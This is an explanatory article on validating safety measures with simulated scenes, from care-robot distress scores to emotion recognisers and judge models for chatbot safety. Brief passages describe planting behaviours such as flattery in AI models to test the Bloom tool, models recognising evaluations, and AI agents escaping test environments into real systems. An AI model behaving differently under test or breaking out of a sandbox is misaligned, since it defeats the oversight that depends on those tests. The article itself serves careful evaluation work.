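# Testing safety measures in simulated scenes before deployment

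## What does it mean to test a safety measure in a simulated scene?

A safety measure is a procedure that turns observations into a score or a label, so that someone can act before harm occurs. Examples include a detector that identifies distress from a face, a rating of how safely a chatbot answers a suicidal user, and a score for how often an AI model deceives people. Before anyone relies on such a measure, testers can run it on simulated scenes built so that they know the right answers, and count how often the measure is correct. Statisticians check their methods this way, and astronomers and robotics engineers do something similar. The hard part is working out what testers can conclude about the real setting from a good result in the simulation.

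### A care robot and its score

Take a robot that keeps an older person company at home and has to raise the alarm when something is wrong. Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *From Companion to Guardian*, built one on a commercial robot dog. Its camera and microphone look for four signs of trouble: a sudden drop of the body, prolonged lying, prolonged eye closure, and phrases such as "I feel dizzy" or "I cannot get up". Software adds up whichever signs are active, using weights that the team chose by hand:

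R = min(1, 0.55 × fall + 0.35 × lying + 0.25 × eyes closed + 0.50 × distress speech)

Each sign counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent. A fall alone gives a score of 0.55. The robot then stops, plays the question "Are you okay?" and waits 60 seconds before it sounds the alarm. If the person also stays on the floor, the score rises to 0.90 and the remaining wait drops to 20 seconds.

The software passed all 105 automated trials, in which the team fed the signs directly into it instead of using the camera and microphone. In 25 further trials, one researcher acted out falls, lying down and closed eyes about 1.2 metres from a camera, and the alarm again came when the rules required it. Meng and colleagues say they did not measure how accurately the system perceives people.

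Whether the robot acts safely given its score is a separate question from whether the score tracks the resident's distress. The trials provide evidence about the robot's actions but hardly any about the score. If a resident sits crying with her eyes open and uses none of the listed phrases, she sets off none of the four signs, so R stays at zero and the robot does nothing, as its rules prescribe. If a resident sleeps through the spoken check, she sets off an alarm after a minute even though nothing is wrong, and this also follows the rules. Conversely, even a perfect distress score would not help a resident if the robot's loudspeaker didn't work.

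*Robots in Nursing Homes* (Malinsky, McNicoll and Gravenstein, 2025) describes a plan for a patrol robot, with separate targets for false alerts and for whether the light, camera and call link work. But the plan's main target, 95 per cent, requires the robot both to detect a fall and to alert staff. If the robot missed that target, the figure alone would not show whether the detector or the alert was at fault.

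### Scenes, known truth and constructs

A *scene* is one simulated situation, visual or conversational, whose contents the tester sets. The *known truth* is the correct answer for that scene, which comes either from how the tester made it or from an independent check. A *test harness* is the set of scenes, controls and scoring code that a tester uses to run a measure repeatedly under known conditions. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) gives a formal version with eight parts, including the system under test and a separate layer that measures its behaviour. When the tester is testing a safety measure, the measure becomes the system under test, and the correct answer has to come from another source.

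The *construct* is the thing a measure should capture, such as distress, as opposed to the signs used to detect it, such as closed eyes or the words "I fell". The term comes from psychological testing, where Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". One of their examples is hunger. An experimenter can fix the hours since an animal last ate, but a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues would not equate those hours with hunger, because they leave out factors such as how much energy the animal has spent.

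The tester of a simulated scene knows what went into it, such as an actor told to look frightened, but that doesn't settle whether the performance amounts to fear. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, trace a substantial share of the safety-relevant failures in emotion recognition to the step where researchers turn emotion into something they can count. For example, common category schemes fold frustration into anger. In dementia care, the nearest established construct is agitation. *Implementation Outcomes for Agitation Detection Technologies in People with Dementia* describes it as emotional distress, excessive movement or aggression, and reports that its prevalence depends on how it is measured. If a tester stages only pacing and shouting, the test omits quiet distress, and its scores won't reveal the omission.

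### A scale that reads two kilos too high

*Reliability* is how far repeated or independent measurements of the same case agree. *Validity* is how far a score reflects the construct and supports the use someone makes of it. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable because its repeated readings agree with each other and with those of a second scale that has the same fault. Its readings are not valid for working out a drug dose from body weight, but they are valid for checking whether someone has lost weight since last month, because the error cancels.

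If a scale reads two kilos too high, weighing the same object repeatedly won't reveal the error, but a ten-kilo test weight will, because the scale will show twelve. A simulated scene is an attempt to provide the same kind of check for a measure of distress or deception, using a case where the correct reading is known in advance.

An attempt to validate a measure of distress can only partly succeed, because distress has no standard unit to check the measure against. Cronbach and Meehl wrote for cases like this, where no outside criterion is entirely adequate. Several kinds of evidence then have to accumulate: groups that should differ do differ, related tests agree, and unrelated tests do not. In one of their methods, which closely resembles a simulated scene, the experimenter induces a change in a person and sees whether the test detects it.

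They also show how such a result can mislead. If a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, it might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Threatening the students with a loss of money instead would help to tell the two apart. Testers could use scenes in the same way for the care robot, with one resident who lies down for a nap and another who lies down in pain. If the score rises equally for both, it measures lying down. Even after a long run of good results, the construct is, in their words, "adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

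### Counting hits and false alarms

For a measure that answers yes or no, the basic results fit in a table of four counts. Suppose a tester stages 150 scenes, 50 with a distressed resident and 100 with a calm one:

| | Resident distressed | Resident calm |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the scene | 45 | 20 |
| Detector does not flag it | 5 | 80 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the measure flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90 per cent. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. Either figure is nearly useless alone, because a detector that flags everything has perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* notes that the right balance for medical tests depends on the purpose, the setting and the disease. Missing a stroke does far more harm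 than needlessly asking "Are you okay?", which favours a sensitive detector, as long as it doesn't raise so many false alarms that staff stop responding to it.

The table also shows that 20 of the detector's 65 alerts, or 31 per cent, were false. Malinsky and colleagues want this share at or below 10 per cent. People easily confuse it with specificity, but unlike sensitivity and specificity, it changes directly with the base rate, meaning how common distress is where staff use the detector.

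### Why testers simulate at all

On a real ward, nobody can fill in the column headings of that table. Malinsky and colleagues plan to sort falls into those reported only by the robot, only by staff, and by both. The study would miss any fall that neither noticed, so the robot's true hit rate could be lower than the study can show. In a staged scene, the tester knows about every fall because the tester arranged it. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, say a key strength of simulation is that some truth is known from how the data were generated. *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data* (2025) contrasts this with real data, where the process that generated the data is unknown.

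Simulated scenes can also be repeated exactly, unlike physical trials, so a tester can change one thing and keep everything else the same. In *AffectSim*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) transferred recorded body movements of people expressing emotions to an animated figure in virtual rooms, then replayed each movement while changing only the camera's view of it. They ran 24 AI emotion recognisers on the results. Moving from the robot's starting view to a well-placed reference view raised the average score from 12.5 to 18.7 per cent on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each emotion equal weight. Both scores are poor, but the change in view caused the difference, which fixed recordings could hardly have isolated. Testers can also vary several factors together, using a factorial design.

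Simulation also lets researchers study events they cannot ethically arrange, such as a volunteer having a stroke or becoming suicidal. Waiting for such events to happen means that people get hurt while researchers collect the data. Morris and colleagues see a use even for simulating conditions that would never occur, since a deliberately extreme case can show where a method fails.

### Four kinds of harness

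Harnesses differ in what they simulate, and with it in where the known truth comes from.

Some tests simulate the surroundings. In AffectSim, the rooms, camera and visible body are computer-generated, but the movement comes from a human performance. Each movement keeps its original label, so a performance recorded as sad is labelled "sad" in every room. To check this, Xing and colleagues had people judge 500 of the transferred movements without seeing the labels. Their answers scored 77.8 per cent on macro-F1 against the original labels. That is decent agreement, but it also means that human observers could not recognise some of the labelled emotions from what they saw.

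Other tests simulate the user, with a language model instructed to play a person talking to the system under test. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) generated 90 conversations between general-purpose chatbots and simulated users with varying levels of suicide risk. The safety measure they tested was a judge model, a language model that scores transcripts against written criteria. Clinicians rated the same transcripts, and the judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The team rightly presents this as evidence of reliability. The clinicians had mixed views on how realistic the simulated users were, and agreement about transcripts cannot establish that a highly rated chatbot keeps real people safer.

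A harness can also simulate the *behaviour of an AI model*. Testers plant a behaviour in a model, such as flattery, and see whether the measure can tell it from an unaltered model. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes a description of one behaviour, generates many scenarios that might provoke it, and estimates how often it occurs. Anthropic, the AI company that released the tool, tried it on ten planted quirks, and it separated altered from unaltered models on nine. On the tenth, self-promotion, staff read the transcripts and found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. The tool was probably right not to separate them, because the testers had planted a behaviour that the model already had.

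The most modest approach simulates only a signal and adds it to real data. Astronomers using the Kepler space telescope look for slight, regular dips in a star's brightness as a planet passes in front of it. In *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII*, Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues (2017) added artificial dips to the telescope's data and counted how many their software accepted as planets. To count false alarms, they ran the software on real brightness records turned upside down or scrambled in time, where anything resembling a planet had to be noise. They use "reliability" to mean the share of accepted candidates that are not noise, rather than agreement between measurements. The advantage of using real data is that its noise includes instrument faults that a programmer might not think to simulate.

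### The simulation gap

Every harness leaves a *simulation gap*, the difference between what happens in it and what happens in the real setting. Roboticists have a useful way of dividing the problem. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the reality gap, which is how far the simulated environment differs from the real one, from the performance gap, which is how far the results differ:

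performance gap = | performance in simulation − performance in reality |

For a distress detector, the measure of performance can be sensitivity. If the detector catches 90 per cent of cases in the test harness and 70 per cent on the ward, the gap is 20 percentage points.

The two gaps need not be the same size. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a robot controller can transfer successfully from an imperfect simulator if it is robust to the differences. By the same reasoning, unrealistic wallpaper does not affect a detector that reads only the positions of a person's joints. A realistic-looking room can still produce misleading results if the simulated person is unrealistic. Robot simulators model people poorly, mostly giving them predefined movements and a few basic reactions. That may be tolerable for a robot that only has to steer around people, but it is much less so for a system that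 has to measure a person's state.

A simulation can also differ from reality in what it counts as success. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulator that counts a part as inserted because it reached the right depth, though it would not hold in a real fixture. A distress harness would make the same error if it counted a scene as distress because the script contains "I cannot get up", since the detector would be rewarded for recognising a phrase. Better graphics would not fix this. Roboticists check the simulator's successes against physical outcomes, and a measure of distress similarly needs to be checked against people who are actually distressed.

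Finally, whoever is in the scene may know it is a test. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their researcher's familiarity with the robot may have affected the staged trials. AI models can also recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. When Anthropic filtered out Bloom conversations that were unrealistic or showed evaluation awareness, the behaviour under study was more common in the remaining conversations.

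## How is a simulated test of a measure designed?

A tester has to work out how a measure could reach the right answer for the wrong reason, and then build scenes in which that reason leads to a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations for testing AI models, points out that when Anthropic calls a model safer than the one before, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval [evaluation] behind it." A claim that a distress detector works depends on the quality of its tests in the same way.

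### Writing down the claim

Before building any scenes, the tester writes down what the score should measure and how people will use it. "Distress" alone is too vague to test. A care home might want to know about every resident who is upset, or only about those who need help within minutes, and these purposes call for different scenes and tolerances for false alarms.

Anthropic's definition of a safety evaluation is specific enough to guide the design of test scenes. The evaluation measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not its specific capabilities. It considers whether the model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. The definition covers a user who asks for instructions for self-harm, and also one who innocently asks for the right dose of a drug and could be hurt by a bad answer. A tester working only from "refuses dangerous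 requests" would probably not write scenes about drug doses.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what an evaluation measured and which claims the result supports. In one of Batalis's examples, someone who can't name the capital of Laos may still pick Vientiane from a list with London, Paris and Rome, so a multiple-choice score is evidence of picking answers and only indirect evidence of recall. In another, which comes close to a simulated scene, testers add errors to published laboratory protocols and see whether an AI model can find them. A high score is not direct evidence that the model can help someone whose experiment has failed, though the skills may overlap.

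### What else could the detector be reading?

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language model benchmarks, recommends measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". Excluding everything else takes most of the effort. The tester lists the signs that tend to accompany the phenomenon and that the measure could detect instead. For example, distressed people may slump, raise their voices or have a carer bending over them. Other signs come from how the tester made the scenes. If one actor plays all the distressed residents and another plays all the calm ones, a detector can score perfectly by telling the two actors apart.

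No such list is complete, so it also helps to block some of the measure's inputs and see how its output changes. If a detector still picks out the distressed residents after the tester masks their bodies and mutes the sound, it must be using something in the background. Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, used blocking in a simulated crowd, where a language model generated each member's reactions to what that member saw, heard and felt. If alarm spread because the members perceived one another, cutting off all their perception should have reduced the spread to a minimum.

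### Crossing distress with posture

Once the tester suspects a particular sign, the remedy is to vary it independently of the construct. Take an invented detector that flags distress in short video clips. Its testers suspect that it reads posture, so they stage 100 clips of each combination of distress and posture and count how many the detector flags:

| | Slumped | Upright |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 95 | 45 |
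| Calm | 60 | 5 |

Suppose the test had used 200 clips in which all the distressed people slumped and all the calm people sat upright. The detector would have flagged 95 per cent of the distressed people and 5 per cent of the calm ones, which looks excellent. But the clips could not have shown whether it was detecting distress or posture, because the two always changed together.

With all four cells, the testers can separate the two. The effect of distress is the average of the distressed cells minus the average of the calm cells, and the effect of posture is the average of the slumped cells minus the average of the upright cells:

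distress effect = (95 + 45)/2 − (60 + 5)/2 = 70 − 32.5 = 37.5 points

posture effect = (95 + 60)/2 − (45 + 5)/2 = 77.5 − 25 = 52.5 points

So the detector responds to distress, but more to posture. The two effects add up to 90 points, the gap between 95 and 5. In the smaller test, all 90 points would have seemed to come from distress.

The testers also check whether distress has the same effect in each posture, because averages like these can hide large differences. Distress adds 35 points among people who slump (95 − 60) and 40 among people who sit upright (45 − 5), so the average of 37.5 is a fair description of both. If it had added 70 points in one posture and 5 in the other, the average would still have been 37.5, but it would have been far from the actual effect in either posture.

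The effect of posture is 15 points larger than the effect of distress. This difference comes entirely from the two cells that the smaller test leaves out, calm people who slump (60 flags) and distressed people who sit upright (45 flags). If the clips are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 29 points, and the interval for the posture effect runs from 45 to 60. The testers therefore have strong evidence that posture matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that it matters more than distress. The comparison also depends on how strongly they varied each factor. If they had staged a slight slump and extreme terror, distress might well have had the larger effect.

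The usefulness of such a detector depends on where it is used. In a home where 80 per cent of distressed residents slump and only 20 per cent of calm ones do, it would flag 85 per cent of the distressed (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 45) and 16 per cent of the calm (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 5). Many people would accept those rates, but the errors would fall on particular residents. Someone with a permanently stooped back could set off false alarms most of the time, and someone who sits upright when frightened would usually get no help.

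Crossing requires many more clips as the list of signs grows. Each yes-or-no sign doubles the number of combinations, so distress and five signs make 64, and 100 clips of each would come to 6,400. Statisticians reduce the number with a fractional factorial design, which uses only some of the combinations. With a well-chosen 16 of the 64, the tester can still separate each factor's average effect from those of the other factors and from the effect of any two factors acting together, but can't tell some of those joint effects apart.

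### Convergent and discriminant evidence

The posture table tests for what psychologists call *convergent evidence*, which is agreement between a measure and an independent measure of the same construct. It also tests for *discriminant evidence*, which shows that the measure can be told apart from measures of other things. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a new measure needs both, and that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with something it should differ from. Across the 400 clips, the detector's flags correlate 0.38 with distress, which is modest convergent evidence, and 0.53 with posture, which counts heavily against the detector.

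Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a "trait-method unit", whose scores depend partly on the trait and partly on the method of measuring it. To separate the two, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and puts all the correlations in a table. Suppose a camera system and a group of carers each rate residents for distress and tiredness. The camera's distress scores should correlate clearly with the carers' distress ratings, and more strongly than with the carers' tiredness ratings. That correlation should also be higher than the one between the camera's own distress and tiredness scores, which is harder to achieve because those scores share a method. When there are several traits, the pattern of correlations among them should be the same for every method.

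Published tests did badly by these standards. Campbell and Fiske re-examined a study that measured hunger and thirst in animals using an activity wheel and an obstruction box, in which an animal has to cross a barrier to reach what it wants. Hunger measured on the wheel correlated 0.48 with hunger measured in the box, but 0.87 with thirst measured on the wheel, about as highly as either wheel measure correlated with itself on a retest. The wheel scores evidently reflected the animals' tendency to run in wheels more than their hunger or thirst. Marsh et al., who have worked on an extended version of the approach, note that researchers still cite it heavily.

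If one language model scores transcripts for both safety and warmth, a high correlation between the scores might mean that safe replies tend to be warm, or only that the model gives pleasant replies high marks for everything. Human raters do this too. Campbell and Fiske cite ratings of teachers in which scores for intelligence correlated 0.63 with scores for quality of voice. Adding a second, very similar judge model doesn't help much, because Campbell and Fiske count agreement between similar methods as reliability and look for validity in agreement between methods that are as different as possible.

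### Decoys and empty scenes

A *decoy* is a scene that contains the signs of the construct but not the construct itself. The calm people who slump are decoys for posture. A resident reading "I cannot get up" aloud from a novel could be a decoy for speech, and sobbing in a television drama could be one for sound. Testers also need scenes of distress without its usual signs, which are easier to forget because nothing seems to be happening in them.

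An *empty scene*, such as one where a resident does a crossword, contains nothing to detect. *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, includes a few such "should-not-fire" cases among the hard ones. Durupinar ran the simulated crowd in a calm setting without striking cues, where members should take their mood from the setting and not from each other. In tests where a behaviour is planted in an AI model, an unaltered model serves the same purpose.

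Testers need many empty scenes, because most of real life is uneventful. If a detector raises no false alarms in 100 of them, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, a detector that checked a room once a minute would raise about 43 false alarms a day.

The rest of the harness should include hard scenes when a person can say beforehand why they are hard. Martin advises against choosing scenes because the current detector gets them wrong. A test built that way reflects the weak spots of one system, and a later system may look better only because it has different weak spots. The set should also include failures from real use, but a set drawn entirely from real use may be too easy, because people sometimes try only what they expect to work.

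### Do the scenes show what they should?

The word "calm" in the posture table means that the testers asked the actors to look calm. To find out whether the actors do, the testers run what psychologists call a *manipulation check*. People who don't know the intended answers watch the clips and judge separately how distressed and how slumped each person looks. The human judgements of AffectSim's transferred movements were a check of this kind.

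In the posture example, this check could overturn the result. Suppose observers saw distress in 40 of the 100 calm, slumped clips, because an actor who slumps tends to look miserable. Many of the detector's 60 flags in that cell would then match what people see, and the scenes would be at fault. Or the actors may have played distress less strongly when sitting upright, which would explain part of the low count of 45. Either problem would make the effect of posture look larger than it is. The testers can rule out both problems if observers find the calm clips calm and the distress equally strong in both postures.

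Sometimes the tester can't set the right answer because it is a matter of judgement, such as whether a chatbot's reply was considerate. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had this difficulty in *TASTE*, which tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the team kept the labels that came with strong confidence. This left 92 pairs of proposals, with human agreement estimated at 77 per cent. The AI model Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

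A model that scored 77 per cent would match the labels about as well as a human researcher does, and it would be hard to say what a much higher score meant. However, the filtering removes the cases that people find hardest to judge, so a measure can pass without any evidence about how it handles them, and there may be many such cases on a ward.

Martin's simpler test for a single scene is that two experts should reach the same verdict on it and the instructions should state everything the scorer will check. If a system fails a scene on every run, the scene itself may be impossible or ambiguous.

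### Scoring blind and running it again

Scorers should not know which answer the tester hopes for. This matters most when they must use judgment, for instance in deciding whether to count an alarm that came just after the end of a clip. A scorer who knows that the clip showed distress will be inclined to count it. An automatic detector doesn't have this bias, but it can still infer the answer from clip length if the distressed clips all run longer than the calm ones. Martin mentions a similar problem in tests of AI agents, where a file or version history left over from an earlier trial can reveal the answer.

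Judge models need blinding too. When Martin's procedure compares a new output with a baseline, the judge receives the two in random order and isn't told which is which. The judge must also be a different model from the one under test. For scoring single outputs, Martin prefers giving the judge a list of claims to check over asking it for a rating from 1 to 5. When the judge is itself the measure being tested, the people who supply the correct answers must not see its scores, because the scores may influence their answers.

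Rerunning a scene unchanged shows how much the score varies on its own. The tester then changes things that should make no difference, such as the wording of a line, the lighting or the random seed (the number that determines a simulator's random choices). Durupinar repeated the step in which a crowd member interprets a situation, using different wordings of the instructions, four language models and several temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Wording and temperature made little difference, but the choice of model affected how strongly a member's personality shaped the reaction, and therefore whether emotion spread through the crowd. A researcher who had used only one model could easily have attributed that model's behavior to crowds in general.

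Repeats add less evidence than their number suggests. If a tester renders one performance under ten kinds of lighting, there are ten clips but still only one performance. A standard formula gives the number of independent clips that a set is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of clips, m is the number per actor, and ρ is the correlation between results for clips of the same actor. With 100 clips from five actors and a ρ of 0.2, the set is equivalent to 100/4.8, or about 21, independent clips. The confidence intervals in the posture example would then be too narrow unless every actor appeared in all four cells. That design would let the testers compare each actor's performances with one another.

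A harness for AI agents must also be isolated from live systems, because agents have left test environments and broken into real computer systems. Reuters reported this in December 2026, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's own models have done it.

### The pass mark and the final run

The tester sets the pass mark before seeing any results, because almost every detector has some figure that sounds good. The detector in the posture example catches 95 per cent of distressed residents who slump. A stricter rule might require it to flag at least 80 per cent of the distressed clips and at most 10 per cent of the calm ones in each posture. The detector would fail, because it flags only 45 per cent of distressed people who sit upright and flags 60 per cent of calm people who slump.

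The pass mark has to specify the scenes as well as the numerical limit. On the 200 clips where posture matches distress, 5 of the detector's 100 alerts are false, well within Malinsky and colleagues' limit of 10 per cent false alerts. On all 400 clips, 65 of its 205 alerts are false, or 32 per cent, which exceeds the limit.

The tester also has to allow for chance. If a detector catches 90 of 100 distressed people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 83 to 94 per cent. For the whole interval to be above 90 per cent, the detector would have to catch 96 of the 100, or the tester would have to stage more clips.

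Even a sensible pass mark means little if the developers have already used the scenes to improve the detector. After enough rounds of running it, looking at its mistakes and changing it, the detector fits the peculiarities of those scenes. Picking the version that scores best on them has a similar effect. Suppose 20 versions of a detector are each right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. On a test of 100 scenes, the best of them will typically score about 87 per cent by luck alone, and on new scenes it will score about 80.

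Martin's procedure therefore uses a held-out set of examples to catch this overfitting while developers make one change at a time. The final run needs scenes that played no part in any of those changes. The tester holds back whole actors, rooms and scripts, because clips set aside at random may show the same people and rooms as the clips used in development. Language models carry a further risk, called contamination, that the test material was already in the model's training data. *Measuring what Matters* recommends preparing for it.

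The same work recommends analysing the errors. Testers often discover signs missing from their list this way. Once developers have used those errors to change the detector, the scenes are no longer unseen, so the next final run needs new ones.

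## Can simulated scenes test measures of human emotion?

A tester can control what a simulated scene looks like but not what a person in it feels. Some researchers who build scenes for emotion detectors therefore transfer acted emotions to animated figures, which gives them full control of the scene, though nobody in it feels anything. Others put people in virtual reality, where they may feel real emotion in an artificial room.

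### Acted emotions on an avatar

AffectSim, the set of virtual rooms described earlier, uses five acted states: angry, fearful, happy, sad and neutral. Xing and colleagues combined the movements of an animated avatar with 57 indoor scenes to make 27,647 episodes. In most, the avatar does something ordinary, such as walking, sitting down or knocking on a door. In others, the robot starts far from the avatar, behind it, or with its view blocked. The avatar's movement loops, so a robot that arrives late still sees all of it, whereas a real resident might cry out only once.

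The team tested the recognisers on 3,941 of these episodes, showing each one from several views. The first view is whatever the robot sees from its starting position. The room camera is fixed, like a security camera. The reference view comes from a simulated observer that has privileged information about the scene and keeps the person's body well framed. The team also let the robot move, using a simple program that looks for the person but has no information about emotion. The average macro-F1 scores, in per cent, were:

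| Recognisers | First view | Room camera | After moving | Reference view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 open-source | 9.9 | 10.3 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| 5 closed-source | 22.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 30.8 |
| All 24 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 18.7 |

The reference view gave the best result of the three fixed conditions for 23 of the 24 recognisers. The room camera hardly helped, which matters to any care home planning to put a camera in the corner of a room. Letting the robot move helped a little, but it got a usable new view in fewer than half of the episodes.

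Xing and colleagues express the benefit of moving as a share of the gap between the first view and the reference view:

recovery = (score after moving − score at first view) / (score at reference view − score at first view)

For the average scores of all 24 recognisers, recovery is (14.3 − 12.5)/(18.7 − 12.5), or 29 per cent. Recovery can exceed 100 per cent because the reference view is not the best possible one. The formula also becomes unstable when the first-view and reference-view scores are close. One version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, scored 6.09 at the first view, 6.11 after moving and 6.12 at the reference view, so a gain of 0.02 points counts as a recovery of 67 per cent. Claude Opus 5 gained almost three points but recovered only 28 per cent.

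The team then trained a recogniser on the avatars and taught a robot where to look and when to stop. The score rose from 32.7 at the first view to 45.5, a recovery of 62 per cent. But the share of fearful episodes the system identified fell by 20.6 percentage points, while the share rose for each of the other four emotions. The system could therefore be a worse alarm for frightened residents in a home, despite its better average.

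### Are these scores better than guessing?

A recogniser that picks one of five emotions at random is right 20 per cent of the time. The chance level for macro-F1 takes a little more work. For sadness, *recall* is the recogniser's sensitivity to sad clips, and *precision* is the share of its "sad" answers that are right. The F1 score combines them, and macro-F1 is the average over the five emotions:

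F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Apart from luck, a recogniser that ignores the video can't get an average F1 above 20 per cent across the five emotions, whatever their balance in the test. If a share p of the clips are sad and it answers "sad" a share q of the time, its precision for sadness will be about p and its recall about q. Its F1 for sadness will then be about 2pq/(p + q), which is never more than the average of p and q. Across the five emotions, the p's add up to 1 and so do the q's, so these averages also add up to 1, and the five F1s can't add up to more than that.

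The published figures imply that, of the 500 movements people labelled, 89 were angry, 113 fearful, 116 happy, 82 sad and 100 neutral. With that balance, picking labels evenly at random would score 19.9 per cent, while answering "neutral" every time would score 6.7 per cent.

So the average recogniser did worse than random guessing, even at the reference view. Only four of the 24 scored above 20 per cent at the first view, and ten did at the reference view. A recogniser that gives nearly the same answer to everything scores around 6 per cent, which is about what Qwen2.5-VL scored.

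The change of view caused the average score to rise from 12.5 to 18.7, but that rise alone doesn't show that the recognisers got more information about emotion. A recogniser that switched from always answering "neutral" to guessing would rise from about 7 to 20 without detecting any emotion. Recognisers that rose well above 20 did get more information about the acted emotion from the better view. Claude Opus 5, for example, rose from 25.5 to 35.7, and the largest version of the open model InternVL2.5 rose from 17.2 to 30.0.

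The 3,941 episodes also provide less independent evidence than that number suggests, because two actors supplied the movements for 2,899 of them and another 210 came from only seven recordings of pairs of people. If the two actors had an unusual way of looking sad, it would affect most of the test.

### Weak recognisers or unfamiliar avatars?

People scored 77.8 per cent on the transferred movements, so the movements carry information that most of the recognisers missed. The comparison somewhat favours people, because each movement was scored by the majority vote of three reviewers, who saw the movement itself rather than the robot's often obstructed first view of it. Even so, people scored far higher than the best recogniser, which reached 35.7 per cent at the reference view.

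One explanation is that the recognisers are poor at reading bodies. Another is that their training included little like AffectSim's avatars, which convey emotion through body movement without facial expressions or voices. When the team trained one recogniser on avatars, its score at the reference view rose from 27.7 to 53.3, so much of the original shortfall came from unfamiliar material rather than a fixed inability to read movement. The comparison is imperfect because the retrained version received 32 frames of video, while most of the open models received eight.

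Research on speech suggests the same. In *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (2026), recognisers trained on human voices did much worse on synthetic ones, even though the researchers had removed synthetic clips in which the emotion was hard to hear. Recognisers trained on synthetic voices also did poorly on human ones. A detector trained on avatars could therefore improve in the test harness but get no better, or even get worse, with people.

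A more direct test would run the same recognisers on ordinary video of the same actors giving the same performances. If they did well on the video but badly on the avatars, the avatars would be the cause of the poor results. Without that comparison, an AffectSim score, low or high, is weak evidence of how a detector would perform on a ward. Xing and colleagues accept that tests on their avatars do not establish that results transfer to the real world.

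### How different is acted emotion from the real thing?

Even perfect avatars would reproduce acted expressions rather than spontaneous ones. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) tested software that recognizes emotion from faces on 937 videos, about half posed and half spontaneous. The software's overall accuracy ranged from 48 to 62 per cent, below that of people. The two best products came close to people on the posed videos, but accuracy was consistently lower on the spontaneous ones.

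Part of that drop may come from the labels. A psychologist told each person in the posed videos which emotion to show. The spontaneous videos showed students watching film and television clips, and the makers of the database picked out moments and labelled them by their own judgement. Some of the software's apparent errors could therefore be mistakes in the labels. The spontaneous set also contained 196 videos of happiness but only 13 of fear and three of anger, so it provides very little evidence about the emotions that a safety measure most needs to detect.

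Acted expressions also tend to be stronger than spontaneous ones. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* reports that observers found posed expressions more intense and less natural, and that more intense expressions were easier to recognise. For voices, *MAJIC* (2026) reports that one recogniser's accuracy fell from about 85 per cent with professional actors to 65 per cent with people without acting training, and another method's fell from 88 to 44 per cent.

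Testers can't simply subtract 20 points from any result obtained with actors, because the difference isn't that regular. *Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports a loss in the opposite direction. A model trained on fairly natural speech scored about 75 per cent on speech of that kind and 47 per cent on theatrical speech. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) tried methods that adjust a recogniser to new material as it runs, and found minimal gains when moving from acted to natural speech. It suggests that these methods work best when everything shifts in the same way, as it might with a change of microphone, and that acted and natural emotion differ in more complicated ways. In one collection it used, the improvised emotions were more intense than the scripted ones.

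Some of the apparent loss outside the studio may come from using the same speakers in training and test data, rather than from acting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) re-tested seven published speech recognisers with no speaker in both sets. Accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points, which suggests that the recognisers had learned a good deal about who was speaking. The 75 per cent in *Distilled HuBERT* may be partly due to the same problem, because its developers chose test clips at random, which could put the same speaker in both sets. AffectSim avoids this by testing on performers who do not appear in the training data.

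### Real feelings in virtual rooms

With virtual reality, researchers can test people who may really be frightened or delighted instead of actors. Researchers usually check a scene by asking people to rate *valence* (how pleasant they feel) and *arousal* (how calm or activated they feel). If the ratings match the intended emotion, they can use the scene to test sensors.

*Affect Recognition in Immersive Room-Scale Environments* (Mavridou, Balaguer-Ballester and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 291 visitors to the Science Museum in London. Each visitor experienced a neutral, a positive and a negative version of a virtual office, with 14 events in each. A separate group had already rated recordings of the offices online. About half the visitors explored on foot, and the others sat and watched a recording inside the headset. All rated their feelings continuously by moving a thumb on a controller,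 while a mask measured their pulse and facial muscle activity.

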